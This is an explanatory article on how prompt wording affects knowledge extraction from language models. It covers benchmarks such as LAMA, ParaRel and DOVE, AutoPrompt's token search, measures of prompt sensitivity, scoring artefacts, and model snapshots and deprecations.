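# Prompt Wording in Knowledge Extraction with Large Language Models, and Whether Prompts Transfer Across Models and Versions

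## What does it mean to extract knowledge from a language model with a prompt?

Knowledge extraction means getting facts into a structured form that a computer can store and search. The usual form is the triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, can produce triples in response to a prompt. The prompt is all the text a model receives for one request: the instruction, any examples, and any document to process. Two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words can yield different facts. This is a problem for researchers measuring what a model has learned, and for engineers who tune a prompt on one model and later have to run it on another.

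### From prompt to answer

Wording matters because a language model predicts each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one of these, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a special token that ends the response.

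Answering a question is the same operation. After the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is in place it does the same for "Darwin", because its training text held a great many questions with answers after them. For a whole sequence of tokens w₁ to w_N, the probabilities multiply:

P(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ P(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1})

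A language model's prediction depends on the wording of the prompt. Replacing "wrote" with "is the author of" makes the model compute a different set of probabilities, so the most probable answer may change. In a conventional database, a query names a stored relation by a fixed identifier, and the software looks up the entry. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) draw this contrast in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* and point out that a query in ordinary language is not guaranteed to succeed.

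Most chat products silently put a system prompt, which sets the model's role and tone, before the user's words. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude runs to thousands of tokens, according to Jurafsky and Martin. So the same question typed into two products reaches their models preceded by different text.

### Facts from memory and facts from a text

People use "knowledge extraction" for two jobs. One is extraction from memory, where the prompt supplies no source and the model has to state a fact it learned in training. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, gave models sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". By their definition, a model knows the fact (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can correctly fill the gap in a sentence that expresses it, so whether it counts as knowing a fact depends on its response to a particular sentence.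 Their set of these sentences, the LAMA benchmark, became a common test of recall. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, did extraction from memory on a much larger scale, prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini repeatedly to collect 101 million triples.

In extraction from text, the prompt contains the source text, and the model has to turn it into records. Polat, Tiddi and Groth, in *Testing Prompt Engineering Methods for Knowledge Extraction from Text*, use a short paragraph about the Porsche Panamera as their running example. It describes a front-engine, rear-wheel-drive luxury car from the German manufacturer Porsche. One triple it yields is (Porsche Panamera, manufacturer, Porsche).

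A wrong answer has different possible causes in each job. If a model does not complete the Dante sentence with "Florence", it may never have learned the fact, or the sentence may have failed to bring it out. An outsider cannot tell which from one attempt. If a model leaves out the manufacturer of the Panamera, the fact was in the prompt, so the problem lies in the instruction, the format or the model's handling of the passage.

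The two jobs can overlap. Polat and colleagues note that a model working from a bare instruction also draws, to some extent, on what it learned in training. Because Porsche is a famous company, a model could add a true triple about it that appears nowhere in the paragraph, and only a check against the paragraph would reveal that.

### The parts of a prompt

An extraction prompt has up to four parts. The instruction names the task. The output schema gives the structure that the answer must follow. Demonstrations are worked examples, each an input with its correct output. The input is the text to process. A prompt without demonstrations is zero-shot, and one with a small number of them is few-shot (or one-shot, if there is a single one). Here is the Panamera request from Polat and colleagues in both versions:

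| Part | Zero-shot prompt | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Extract knowledge triples from the text." | The same |
| Output schema | "Return the triples in JSON format." | The same |
| Demonstrations | None | Three, including a sentence saying that the Amazon flows through Brazil and Peru, paired with (Amazon River, country, Brazil) and (Amazon River, country, Peru) |
| Input | The Panamera paragraph, then the cue "Your answer:" | The same |

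JSON is a common text format for data, with labelled fields and lists. Asking for "JSON" specifies the schema only loosely. It leaves open what to call the fields, whether each triple should be a list or a set of named entries, and which relation labels are acceptable. The demonstrations narrow this down without further instructions, because each one includes a finished answer, with a single field called "Triples" that holds lists of three items. They also indicate roughly how general a relation should be. The Amazon example uses the label "Country", where another annotator might have preferred "flows through". A stricter schema would specify these details, for instance with a closed list of permitted relations. Polat and colleagues chose not to supply one because they wanted to see everything a model would extract.

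A prompt template is the fixed text of a prompt, with a slot for the input. Polat and colleagues ran each of their templates on 446 passages, putting a new passage into the slot each time. Researchers who compare prompts nearly always compare templates, and a template's score is an average over many inputs.

Unlike training, demonstrations don't change the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its predictions. They only change the text that the model conditions on, so their effect is gone when the next conversation starts. Researchers call this use of demonstrations in-context learning.

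### Base models, instruction-tuned models and versions

How much an instruction can achieve depends on how the developers trained the model. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin reprint examples of this failure from early work on OpenAI's GPT models. In one, a model asked to translate "The small dog" into French produced "The small dog crossed the road," which is a reasonable continuation of the text but useless as a translation.

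Instruction tuning fixes much of this. Developers train the base model further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses, adjusting its weights to make each response more probable given its instruction. In later stages, the model usually learns to favour answers that people prefer and, on tasks such as mathematics, answers that a program can verify.

Petroni and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues worked with BERT, a small model from 2018 that fills gaps using the words on both sides. It has had no instruction tuning, so they had to phrase every question as an incomplete sentence. Polat and colleagues gave direct instructions to GPT-4 and to the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. A finding about how BERT reacts to a reworded sentence may not carry over to a model whose developers trained it to treat many phrasings of a request alike.

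The model behind a name can also change over time. OpenAI's developer reference lists "gpt-4o" beside "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". The dated names refer to snapshots, which are frozen versions, while the undated name is an alias for whichever snapshot OpenAI chooses. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that "gpt-4o" currently points to the August 2024 snapshot and asks when that began. Other names are meant to change models. An August 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* announces an update to "chat-latest", which points to the newest model. A program that calls such a name can end up running on a different model without any change to its code or prompt.

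Choosing a dated snapshot avoids this. Researchers want snapshots for that reason. *Feature Request*, another post on the forum, asks OpenAI for a dated version of a GPT-5 model so that its behaviour will not change after results are published. But a snapshot is available only while the company serves it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records a notice of 8 May 2026 that gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest would shut down on 10 August. Anyone with a prompt tuned on either had to move it to another model. Users of open-weight models can keep an old copy running for as long as they like, because the developers publish the weights for download.

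### Scoring what comes back

To score extraction from text, researchers need a reference list of the triples that count as correct for each passage. Suppose the list for one passage has five triples, and a model returns four, of which three are on the list. Precision is the share of the returned triples that are correct, here 3/4, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the reference triples that the model found, here 3/5, or 0.60. F1 combines the two:

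F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The formula keeps F1 close to the lower of precision and recall. A model that returned sixty triples, including all five correct ones, would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.08. Its F1 would be 0.15, whereas the ordinary average of the two would be 0.54.

All three numbers depend on what counts as a match. Under strict matching, a triple must agree with the reference word for word. In one example from Polat and colleagues, GPT-4 returned the relation "founding member of" where the reference had "member of". Strict matching marks this answer wrong even though it is more specific. A low F1 can therefore reflect different labels as well as missed facts, and a prompt that gets the model to use the reference's labels will raise F1 even if it doesn't improve the model's comprehension of the passage.

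Extraction from memory usually has one correct answer per question, so a simpler measure is enough. Precision at 1 is the share of questions for which the model's most probable answer is correct. (Jiang and colleagues call it accuracy.) Four of the BERT results that Petroni and colleagues print show how it works. BERT correctly gave Paris as the place where the composer Adolphe Adam died and Apple as the maker of the iPod Touch. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it ranked Rome narrowly ahead of the correct answer, Florence. For the developer of the JDK, a kit for Java programmers, its top answer was IBM, and the correct answer, Oracle, was not in the top five. Precision at 1 on these four questions is 2/4, or 0.50. Precision at 5, which gives credit for a correct answer anywhere in the top five, is 3/4, because the question about Conti now counts.

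### Why one prompt's score is at best a lower bound

The Conti result shows that a small difference can separate a correct answer from an incorrect one, and rewording the prompt can be enough to change the outcome. When Jiang and colleagues had BERT complete "DirectX is developed by", its top answer was Intel, although DirectX is Microsoft software. With "created" in place of "developed", the top answer was Microsoft. Converted to probabilities, their figures give Intel about 35% and Microsoft about 11% under the first wording, and about 10% and 11% under the second. The new verb removed most of the wrong answer's probability while barely changing the right answer's, and that alone raises the score on this fact from 0 to 1.

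An experimenter who had tried only "developed" would have concluded that BERT had not learned who made DirectX. When Petroni and colleagues introduced their test, they wrote one template by hand for each relation and found that, for some relations, other templates did better or worse. They therefore argued that their scores were a lower bound on the models' knowledge. They compared this to a database that stores employment under the label "works-For", where a query for "is-working-for" returns nothing even though the facts are there. Jiang and colleagues add that a prompt may fail to retrieve a fact if the model learned it from sentences worded quite differently, for example "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu" when the prompt says "was born in".

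Let A(t) be the share of facts that a model gets right with template t. If every right answer reflects a fact the model has learned, then the share it knows is at least the highest A(t) of any template. An experimenter who has tried only one template cannot tell how far its score falls below that maximum. Hu and colleagues make the same argument about their much larger collection of triples, which they say came from one way of prompting when better ones may exist.

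The condition about right answers is the weak point. A model can also name the right city because it is a common answer to questions of that type, and Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT may have learned which words tend to occur together without understanding them. If some prompts encourage lucky guesses, a higher score may not mean more knowledge, and even the lower bound is open to question. The evidence on rewording, discussed below, bears on this dispute.

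## How is sensitivity to wording measured?

Two prompt templates can earn the same score and still get different facts right. Suppose a researcher asks a model for ten facts, once in wording A and once in wording B, with these results:

| | Facts 1–2 | Facts 3–6 | Facts 7–8 | Facts 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Wording B | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |

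Each wording scores 60%, but the model gets only four of the ten facts right under both wordings (40%) and gets eight right under at least one (80%). Prompt sensitivity is a change in output between prompts that ask for the same thing. Whether this example counts as prompt sensitivity depends on the measure. To calculate several measures, we assume that all ten questions share the same four possible answers, and that the model's wrong answers to facts 9 and 10 don't change with the wording.

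### Measures based on the answers

The simplest measure is the spread, which Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, define as the gap between the best and the worst prompt. With A(t) again standing for the share of facts that a model gets right with template t:

spread = max A(t) − min A(t)

In the example, the spread is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0, even though wording B loses two facts and gains two others. The changes cancel out in the average.

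*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) avoids this by looking at each question before averaging. It proposes reporting strict accuracy (right under every wording), expected accuracy (the average over wordings) and "any" accuracy (right under at least one), which here come to 40%, 60% and 80%. "Any" accuracy can overstate what a model has learned because it also counts lucky guesses. A model that guessed independently among four options for each wording would reach 25% with one wording, 44% with two and 94% with ten.

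Other measures don't require known correct answers, so they can be used when nobody has checked the facts. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses the share of paraphrases that produce the most common answer. That share is 1 for the six facts where both wordings produce the same answer and 0.5 for the other four, so the average is 0.80. Facts 9 and 10 count as perfectly stable because the model gives the same wrong answer to both wordings.

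Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, use entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is distributed. Let p(y|x) be the share of rewordings under which the model gives answer y to question x, and let C be the number of possible answers. Then:

sensitivity(x) = −Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x) / ln C

The result is 0 if every rewording produces the same answer and 1 if the answers fall evenly across all the options. The answers for Fact 1 split evenly between two options, so its sensitivity is ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. With four such facts out of ten and the other six at 0, the average is 0.20.

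Their companion measure, consistency, compares two questions x and x′ that have the same correct answer:

consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(y|x) − p(y|x′)|

Suppose the correct answer to facts 1, 3 and 7 is Paris. The model answers Paris for fact 3 under both wordings but for fact 1 under only one, so facts 1 and 3 have a consistency of 0.5. It answers Paris for fact 7 only under the other wording. If its wrong answer to facts 1 and 7 is Lyon, those two facts have a consistency of 1. The formula averages over prompts before comparing facts, so the result doesn't show which prompt caused which error.

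Errica and colleagues tried both measures on five text classification datasets, with 30 rewordings of each task description and four models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. In one dataset, the task is to classify questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person or a number. The ten questions on which Llama 3 was most sensitive all concerned dates, such as when Hiroshima was bombed. When the researchers added a sentence stating that dates belong to the class "Number", correct answers rose from 152 of 300 to 259. Low sensitivity does not guarantee accuracy. On a dataset of scientific texts, Llama 3 had a sensitivity of only 0.04 but an F1 of 0.63.

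### A measure based on probabilities

All of these measures miss a change in confidence that leaves the answer the same. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, compare the probabilities themselves. They collect a response y_j to each of N prompts x_j, and then check how much less or more probable that response becomes under each of the other prompts:

ψ = 1/(N(N−1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/L_j) · |ln( P(y_j|x_i) / P(y_j|x_j) )|

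Dividing by L_j, the length of the response in tokens, keeps long answers from counting for more. The POSIX index is the average of ψ over a dataset.

In the DirectX example, changing "developed" to "created" lowered the probability of BERT's first answer, Intel, from about 35% to 10%, which contributes |ln(0.10/0.35)| ≈ 1.25. The probability of its second answer, Microsoft, stayed at about 11%, which contributes nothing. Half the sum gives ψ ≈ 0.63. For the ten facts, a table of right and wrong answers is not enough to compute ψ, because ψ depends on the probabilities of the answers. Fact 3, which was right both times, would still add to ψ if the probability of its answer fell from 0.9 to 0.6.

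Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight small open-weight models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, changing the template's layout had the largest effect, with a sensitivity index between 0.81 and 1.67. For paraphrases, the index was below 0.2 in seven of the eight models. On open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect for every model except the two OLMo versions, and the instruction-tuned versions were more sensitive to them than the base models. Adding one demonstration to the prompt cut the layout effect from 1.22 to 0.20 for the Mistral base model, but only from 1.46 to 1.39 for the instruction-tuned version.

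The index requires the probability of a chosen response under a chosen prompt, which many commercial services do not provide. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of prompts.

### Wording against reruns

A model can also change its answer when the prompt stays the same. This rerun variation is partly by design, since the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, but a hosted model's answers can still vary between runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work in which differences in computing infrastructure alone changed accuracy at temperature 0, with standard deviations of up to nine points.

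So the four facts that changed between wordings A and B don't yet prove that the wording had an effect. Suppose the researcher runs wording A again and the model gets facts 1 to 5 and 7 right. The results for facts 6 and 7 have changed although the wording is the same. The two runs of A agree on whether the model was right for eight of the ten facts, and A and B agree for six. Only the difference between 80% and 60% might be due to wording, and with ten facts it could easily be chance.

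*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared rerunning a prompt with rewording it, using a labelling task at temperature 0. It reports agreement as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Repeating the identical prompt gave kappas of 0.95 and 0.91 in two checks, while a rewrite with the same meaning gave 0.68, so rewording clearly had a larger effect than rerunning.

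*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured how much of the variance in creative output came from the prompt and how much from rerunning the same prompt. For originality, the prompt accounted for 36% and reruns for 11%. For fluency, the prompt accounted for 4% and reruns for 34%, so comparing prompts on fluency after one run each would mostly measure noise.

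Noise can hide a wording effect as well as imitate one. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests models that grade other models' output, measures how often a model agrees with itself when the prompt is identical, and how much that agreement drops when the prompt is paraphrased. Paraphrasing lowered agreement on all four tasks. But one model disagreed with itself on more than a fifth of identical prompts, which leaves less room for a wording effect to show.

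A common shortcut is to run each prompt once and attribute every change to the prompt. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, split the variance in right and wrong answers into a part due to some questions being harder than others and a part due to the same question changing between right and wrong:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

For the ten facts, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each of the four changing facts has a variance of 0.25, so V_prompt is 4 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.10, or 42% of the total. The spread on the same data was zero. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their prompt share includes rerun variation, and they call it an upper bound.

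Reruns of the same prompt are the right baseline for testing whether wording matters at all, but researchers need paraphrases to test whether a particular change matters more than an ordinary rewording. In *Compared to What?* (2026), 14 effects were significant against reruns, but 12 of those were not significant against paraphrases. The two tests also used different statistics, so the change of baseline may not explain the whole drop.

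### How many prompts and how many runs?

Messing gives a formula for the uncertainty of an average score. Simplified to one model at one temperature, with N questions, V prompts and R runs of each combination, it is:

Var(average) = σ²_question/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_question×prompt/(N·V) + σ²_rerun/(N·V·R)

The second term does not contain N. If accuracy differs between prompts with a standard deviation of three points, a test with a single prompt has an error of about three points no matter how many questions it includes. Using ten prompts reduces that to about one point. Extra runs shrink only the last term, which is usually small because it is also divided by the numbers of questions and prompts.

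On MMLU, Messing used a pilot of 30 questions to decide how to allocate a fixed number of model calls. The resulting plan was to add more questions first, then more prompts once the questions ran out. At large budgets, this plan had about half the error of a test that used only one prompt. Using the calls to run a single prompt three times was even worse, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the plan.

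The number of prompts needed depends on what is being measured. Averages and standard deviations stabilize after relatively few prompts. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, got closely matching results on one benchmark with 12 templates and with more than 100. But the gap between the best and worst prompts keeps growing as a researcher tries more of them, so it means little unless the number of prompts is also reported. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), the gap for Llama 2 70B between the best and worst paraphrase of each request averaged 16 points with two paraphrases and 45 with eleven.

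For an average score, a dozen wordings and at least two runs of each are a sensible start, with more runs if the first two often disagree. Claims about a single fact need more runs, because a model that gets the fact right half the time will still get it right twice in a row one time in four.

The wordings must also ask for the same thing. For *State of What Art?* (2024), which argues for evaluating models on many prompts instead of one, people checked paraphrases written by a language model and accepted 90% for one benchmark and 84% for another. Without such a check, some of the measured sensitivity is just the model responding correctly to a different request.

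### FormatSpread and DOVE

The best-known figure in this field, a swing of 76 points, comes from Sclar and colleagues and is now mainly of historical interest. Their program, FormatSpread, keeps the instruction and demonstrations fixed and varies only the formatting, such as capitals, line breaks, the punctuation after a field name, or whether options are labelled with letters or Roman numerals. Testing every format in full would take a lot of computation, so the program tries formats on small batches of questions and concentrates on the promising ones. It uses half its evaluations to search for the best format and half to search for the worst.

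The researchers applied it to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks with Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points and the maximum was 76, from Llama 2 13B. In one example, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When either Llama 2 13B or 70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under another format about 14% of the time.

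*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied five features of the prompt at once, using 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets. It combined 13 phrasings of the instruction with 6 ways of labelling the options, 7 separators, 6 orders of the options, and either no demonstrations or five, which makes 6,552 versions of each question. It ran these on five small open-weight models from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families, and the more than 250 million outputs are free to download.

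Accuracy often differed by more than ten points between versions of a prompt. For Mistral 7B, the phrasing of the instruction alone changed accuracy by eight points, averaged over everything else that varied. Demonstrations narrowed the range, but it stayed above 20 points on several datasets. Models answered some questions correctly, and others incorrectly, under every version, so their sensitivity is concentrated in the remaining questions.

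The most dramatic result is OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, which ranged from 1% to 99%. This range may reflect a preference for a position more than a reaction to wording. One of DOVE's answer orders always puts the correct option first, and a model that almost always chooses the first option would score close to 100% on it even if it could not answer the questions.

### When the scoring is at fault

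Some of the measured sensitivity comes from the software that marks the answers. In Messing's MMLU test, four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt effects made up 2.7% of the variance of the average. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran on until the length limit cut them off. Messing excluded this prompt, but marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

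Hua and colleagues argue that this problem is widespread. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They scored the results both with the traditional automatic methods and with an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether each answer means the same as the reference.

Traditional scoring methods misjudge some answers. Word matching gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the reference is "50 years". Likelihood scoring, which is common for multiple choice, picks the option with the highest probability as the next piece of text instead of letting the model write an answer. But under one of the 12 templates, the reply should begin "I have chosen option". A model that follows this instruction will give most of its probability to "I", and the small probabilities left for the options may be a poor guide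 to the answer it would have written.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% under likelihood scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points with likelihood scoring and half a point with the judge. The judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open-weight models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the traditional scorer already recognised equivalent formulas, the judge made almost no difference.

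The effect also appears in an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, for which using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 2 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. This casts doubt on the large swings reported in earlier work, since FormatSpread's results for Llama 2 also relied on comparing the probabilities of the options. However, Hua and colleagues did not rerun those tasks, so the question remains open.

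Some sensitivity remains even with better scoring. Hua and colleagues had three students mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, and the verdict was the same for all 12 templates on 73% of the questions. This figure ranged from 52% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 88% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts from memory. Two given wordings probably disagree on fewer than the remaining 27% of questions, because 12 templates offer many chances for one odd result. There were also no reruns to show how often the verdict changes when the wording stays the same.

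Of these figures, the 88% comes from the task closest to extraction from memory, but the test was mild. The SimpleQA templates only added a sentence of encouragement before the question, such as an invitation to think like a detective, and never reworded the question. Questions that the model got wrong all 12 times also count as agreement.

Romanou and colleagues did reword the questions, and they tested more recent models. They tried three kinds of paraphrase on six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in accuracy. This drop averaged 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Typos and similar damage to words lowered accuracy more, by 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively. Paraphrasing therefore affects the average score much less than the early results implied, at least for some models.

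Small changes in the average score are more reassuring for someone ranking models than for someone building a database, where each changed answer is a different record. Some apparent scoring artefacts are also real failures in an extraction system. If the program that loads the records expects JSON and the model replies with a correct sentence, a judge would accept the answer, but the fact would be missing from the database.

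## How much does rewording a question change the facts a model recalls?

Rewording a question greatly changed which facts the models of 2019 to 2021 recalled. Better prompts raised the share of facts that BERT recalled on the LAMA benchmark from 31% to 43%, and for one relation, replacing "in" with "at" added 23 points. Researchers first took these gains as evidence that BERT knew more than earlier tests had shown, but later controls showed that some of the improved prompts supplied answers themselves. Paraphrasing tends to affect larger and newer models less, but the form of a question, especially its direction, can still determine whether a model produces a fact.

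### Hand-written and mined prompts

The main part of LAMA covers 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public database, spread across 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. Petroni and colleagues kept only facts whose answer is a single token. With their hand-written templates, BERT-base (110 million parameters) answered 31.1% correctly and BERT-large (340 million) answered 32.3%. The correct answer was among BERT's top ten about 60% of the time, so a better prompt might move more of the correct answers to first place.

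Jiang and colleagues searched for better prompts automatically. Their first method finds Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact, and turns the words between them into a template, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes "X was born in Y". This fails when the important word comes before both names, as in "The capital of France is Paris". For those sentences, a parser traces the grammatical links between the names and produces "capital of X is Y". The second method translates an existing template into German and back, which gives up to 49 variants. They scored the candidates on a separate set of facts, roughly 950 per relation, and published the collection as LPAQA.

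Using the best single prompt for each relation raised accuracy to 34.1% for BERT-base and 39.4% for BERT-large. Combining prompts did better still. Each candidate answer y for a subject x gets a score

s(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ log P(y | x, tᵢ)

where tᵢ is a template and wᵢ is a weight learned from the separate facts. Because the formula adds logarithms, one heavily weighted template that makes an answer very improbable can rule it out. This brought the two models to 39.6% and 43.9%. Their "any" accuracy, the share of facts that at least one prompt retrieves, was 52.6% and 56.1%.

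Some of the individual changes were tiny:

| Relation | Change in accuracy (points) | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | +60.0 | X is affiliated with the Y religion | X who converted to Y |
| Position in a team | +23.2 | X plays in Y position | X plays at Y position |
| Subclass | +22.7 | X is a subclass of Y | X is a type of Y |
| Country of origin | +10.8 | X was created in Y | X was made in Y |

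These are hand-picked examples of large gains. Across all pairs of prompts, the amount of text that differed was only weakly correlated (0.25) with how often BERT got a fact right with one prompt but not the other, so an engineer can't assume that a small edit will have little effect on which facts the model recalls.

### How AutoPrompt searches for a prompt

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) dropped the requirement that prompts be readable English. Its program searches for any string of tokens that makes the correct answers more probable. Each prompt consists of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens and a gap for the answer, and all facts of a relation share the same triggers. For each relation, the program uses up to 1,000 facts with known answers, none of them from the LAMA test. It uses 80% of these facts for the search and 20% to check the results.

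With about 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary, five positions allow more than 10²² prompts, far too many to try. AutoPrompt narrows the choice with a gradient. Inside the model, each token is represented by a list of numbers called its embedding, and the gradient indicates how the probability of the correct answer would respond to small changes in those numbers. The search works as follows:

1. Put a neutral placeholder in every trigger position.
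2. Run a batch of facts through the model and compute the gradient for one of the trigger positions.
3. Estimate how well each token w in the vocabulary would do in that position, using score(w) = e_w · ∇ log P(correct answer | prompt), where e_w is the embedding of w. Keep the k tokens with the highest scores.
4. Run the model with each of these k tokens on a second batch of facts, and keep the one that makes the correct answers most probable.
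5. Repeat for many rounds, checking the prompt on the held-out 20% after each, and return the best prompt from the whole search.

Step 4 is necessary because the gradient is accurate only for small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. Shin and colleagues also barred the trigger positions from containing proper nouns or any token that was a correct answer in the training facts. Otherwise the program could have raised its score by writing a common answer into the prompt.

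With seven triggers, BERT-base reached 43.3%. The five-trigger prompts, which scored 42.9%, beat the hand-written templates on 35 of the 41 relations, but the results varied widely:

| Relation | Hand-written template | Hand-written | LPAQA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | X is Y citizen | 0.0% | 41.5% | 46.7% |
| Position in a team | X plays in Y position | 0.5% | 23.7% | 41.7% |
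| Continent | X is located in Y | 25.4% | 18.6% | 70.4% |
| Birthplace | X was born in Y | 21.1% | 20.9% | 19.9% |
| Capital | X is the capital of Y | 73.9% | 59.8% | 40.2% |

BERT's score of zero for citizenship is a poor measure of its knowledge, because the prompt "X is Y citizen" calls for an adjective such as "Norwegian", while the answer key has "Norway". LPAQA's "X is a citizen of Y" fixes the grammar and raises the score by 41 points. AutoPrompt's version, "X m³ badminton pieces internationally representing Y", makes no sense, but a country's name could follow its last words. For capitals, however, the obvious English wording worked much better than any prompt the search found.

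Shin and colleagues also tested extraction from text by placing a sentence that states the fact before the prompt. BERT then found the answer 90.7% of the time with AutoPrompt and 69.1% with the hand-written templates. To see how much of this came from memory, they replaced the true answers in the sentences with false ones, for example changing the actor Ryo Kase's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire. Accuracy fell to 56.4% and 28.0%, which showed that much of BERT's apparent skill at reading had been recall. An older system trained specifically to extract relations stayed between 58% and 59% in both conditions.

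### Do paraphrases produce the same answer?

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) measured how often rewording changes individual answers. They built a test called ParaRel, with 328 templates for 38 relations. They took templates from LAMA and LPAQA, added others from Wikipedia sentences, and wrote some themselves. Graduate students checked a sample and accepted 95.5% as true paraphrases. The models chose from a list of possible answers for each relation, which made the task easier than LAMA.

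On the 31 relations that allow only one correct answer, BERT-large gave the same answer to two paraphrases 61.1% of the time. Agreement ranged from 44% for ownership to 92% for capitals. Random variation between runs is very unlikely to explain the disagreements, because the test always takes the most probable answer. Asked about the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, BERT-large correctly completed "was born in" with Amsterdam, but completed "is native to" with Madagascar and "is a ___-born person" with Luxembourg.

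BERT-large got 48.1% of facts right with the original LAMA template, 29.5% right with every paraphrase, and 65.7% right with at least one. A researcher could report that BERT knows less than a third of these facts or almost two thirds, depending on how strictly they define knowing. Answers were more consistent where the model had some relevant knowledge. Pairs of paraphrases agreed 65.2% of the time on facts that at least one paraphrase retrieved, compared with 48.1% on the rest.

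Further training can make a model's answers depend less on wording. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base further on three relations, with a penalty for giving different predictions to paraphrases. On 25 other relations, agreement between paraphrases rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts the model got right under every paraphrase rose from 27.3% to 33.2%.

However, agreement alone is a poor goal, because a program that always gives the most common answer for a relation has 100% agreement but is right 23.1% of the time.

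### Does a tuned prompt uncover the answer or supply it?

That simple program, known as a majority baseline, also matters for LAMA, where it scores 22.0%, about two thirds of what BERT-base scored with hand-written templates, even though it ignores the subject. It does so well because some relations have one very common answer. French accounts for 60% of the native-language examples, and Antarctica for 72% of the continent examples. A prompt that made BERT answer "Antarctica" every time would do about as well as the 70.4% that AutoPrompt achieved on continents.

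The baseline indicates where a score is good evidence of knowledge. For capitals and their countries, where almost every fact has a different answer, the baseline gets 1.8% and BERT-base gets 68.0%. For relations where one subject can have several correct answers, such as which countries share a border, the baseline gets 22.0% and BERT-base gets only 24.7%, which a model could get with very little knowledge. The difference between the two scores isn't the share of facts that BERT knows, because the baseline and BERT may be right about different facts.

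To address this, Jiang and colleagues also averaged accuracy over distinct answers, so that "French" counts no more than any other language. The baseline then falls to 2.2%. BERT-base scores 22.8% with both the hand-written templates and the best single prompts from LPAQA, so the three-point gain disappears. Weighted combinations of prompts still raise its score to 26.6%, and BERT-large still improves with single prompts, from 25.7% to 28.1%.

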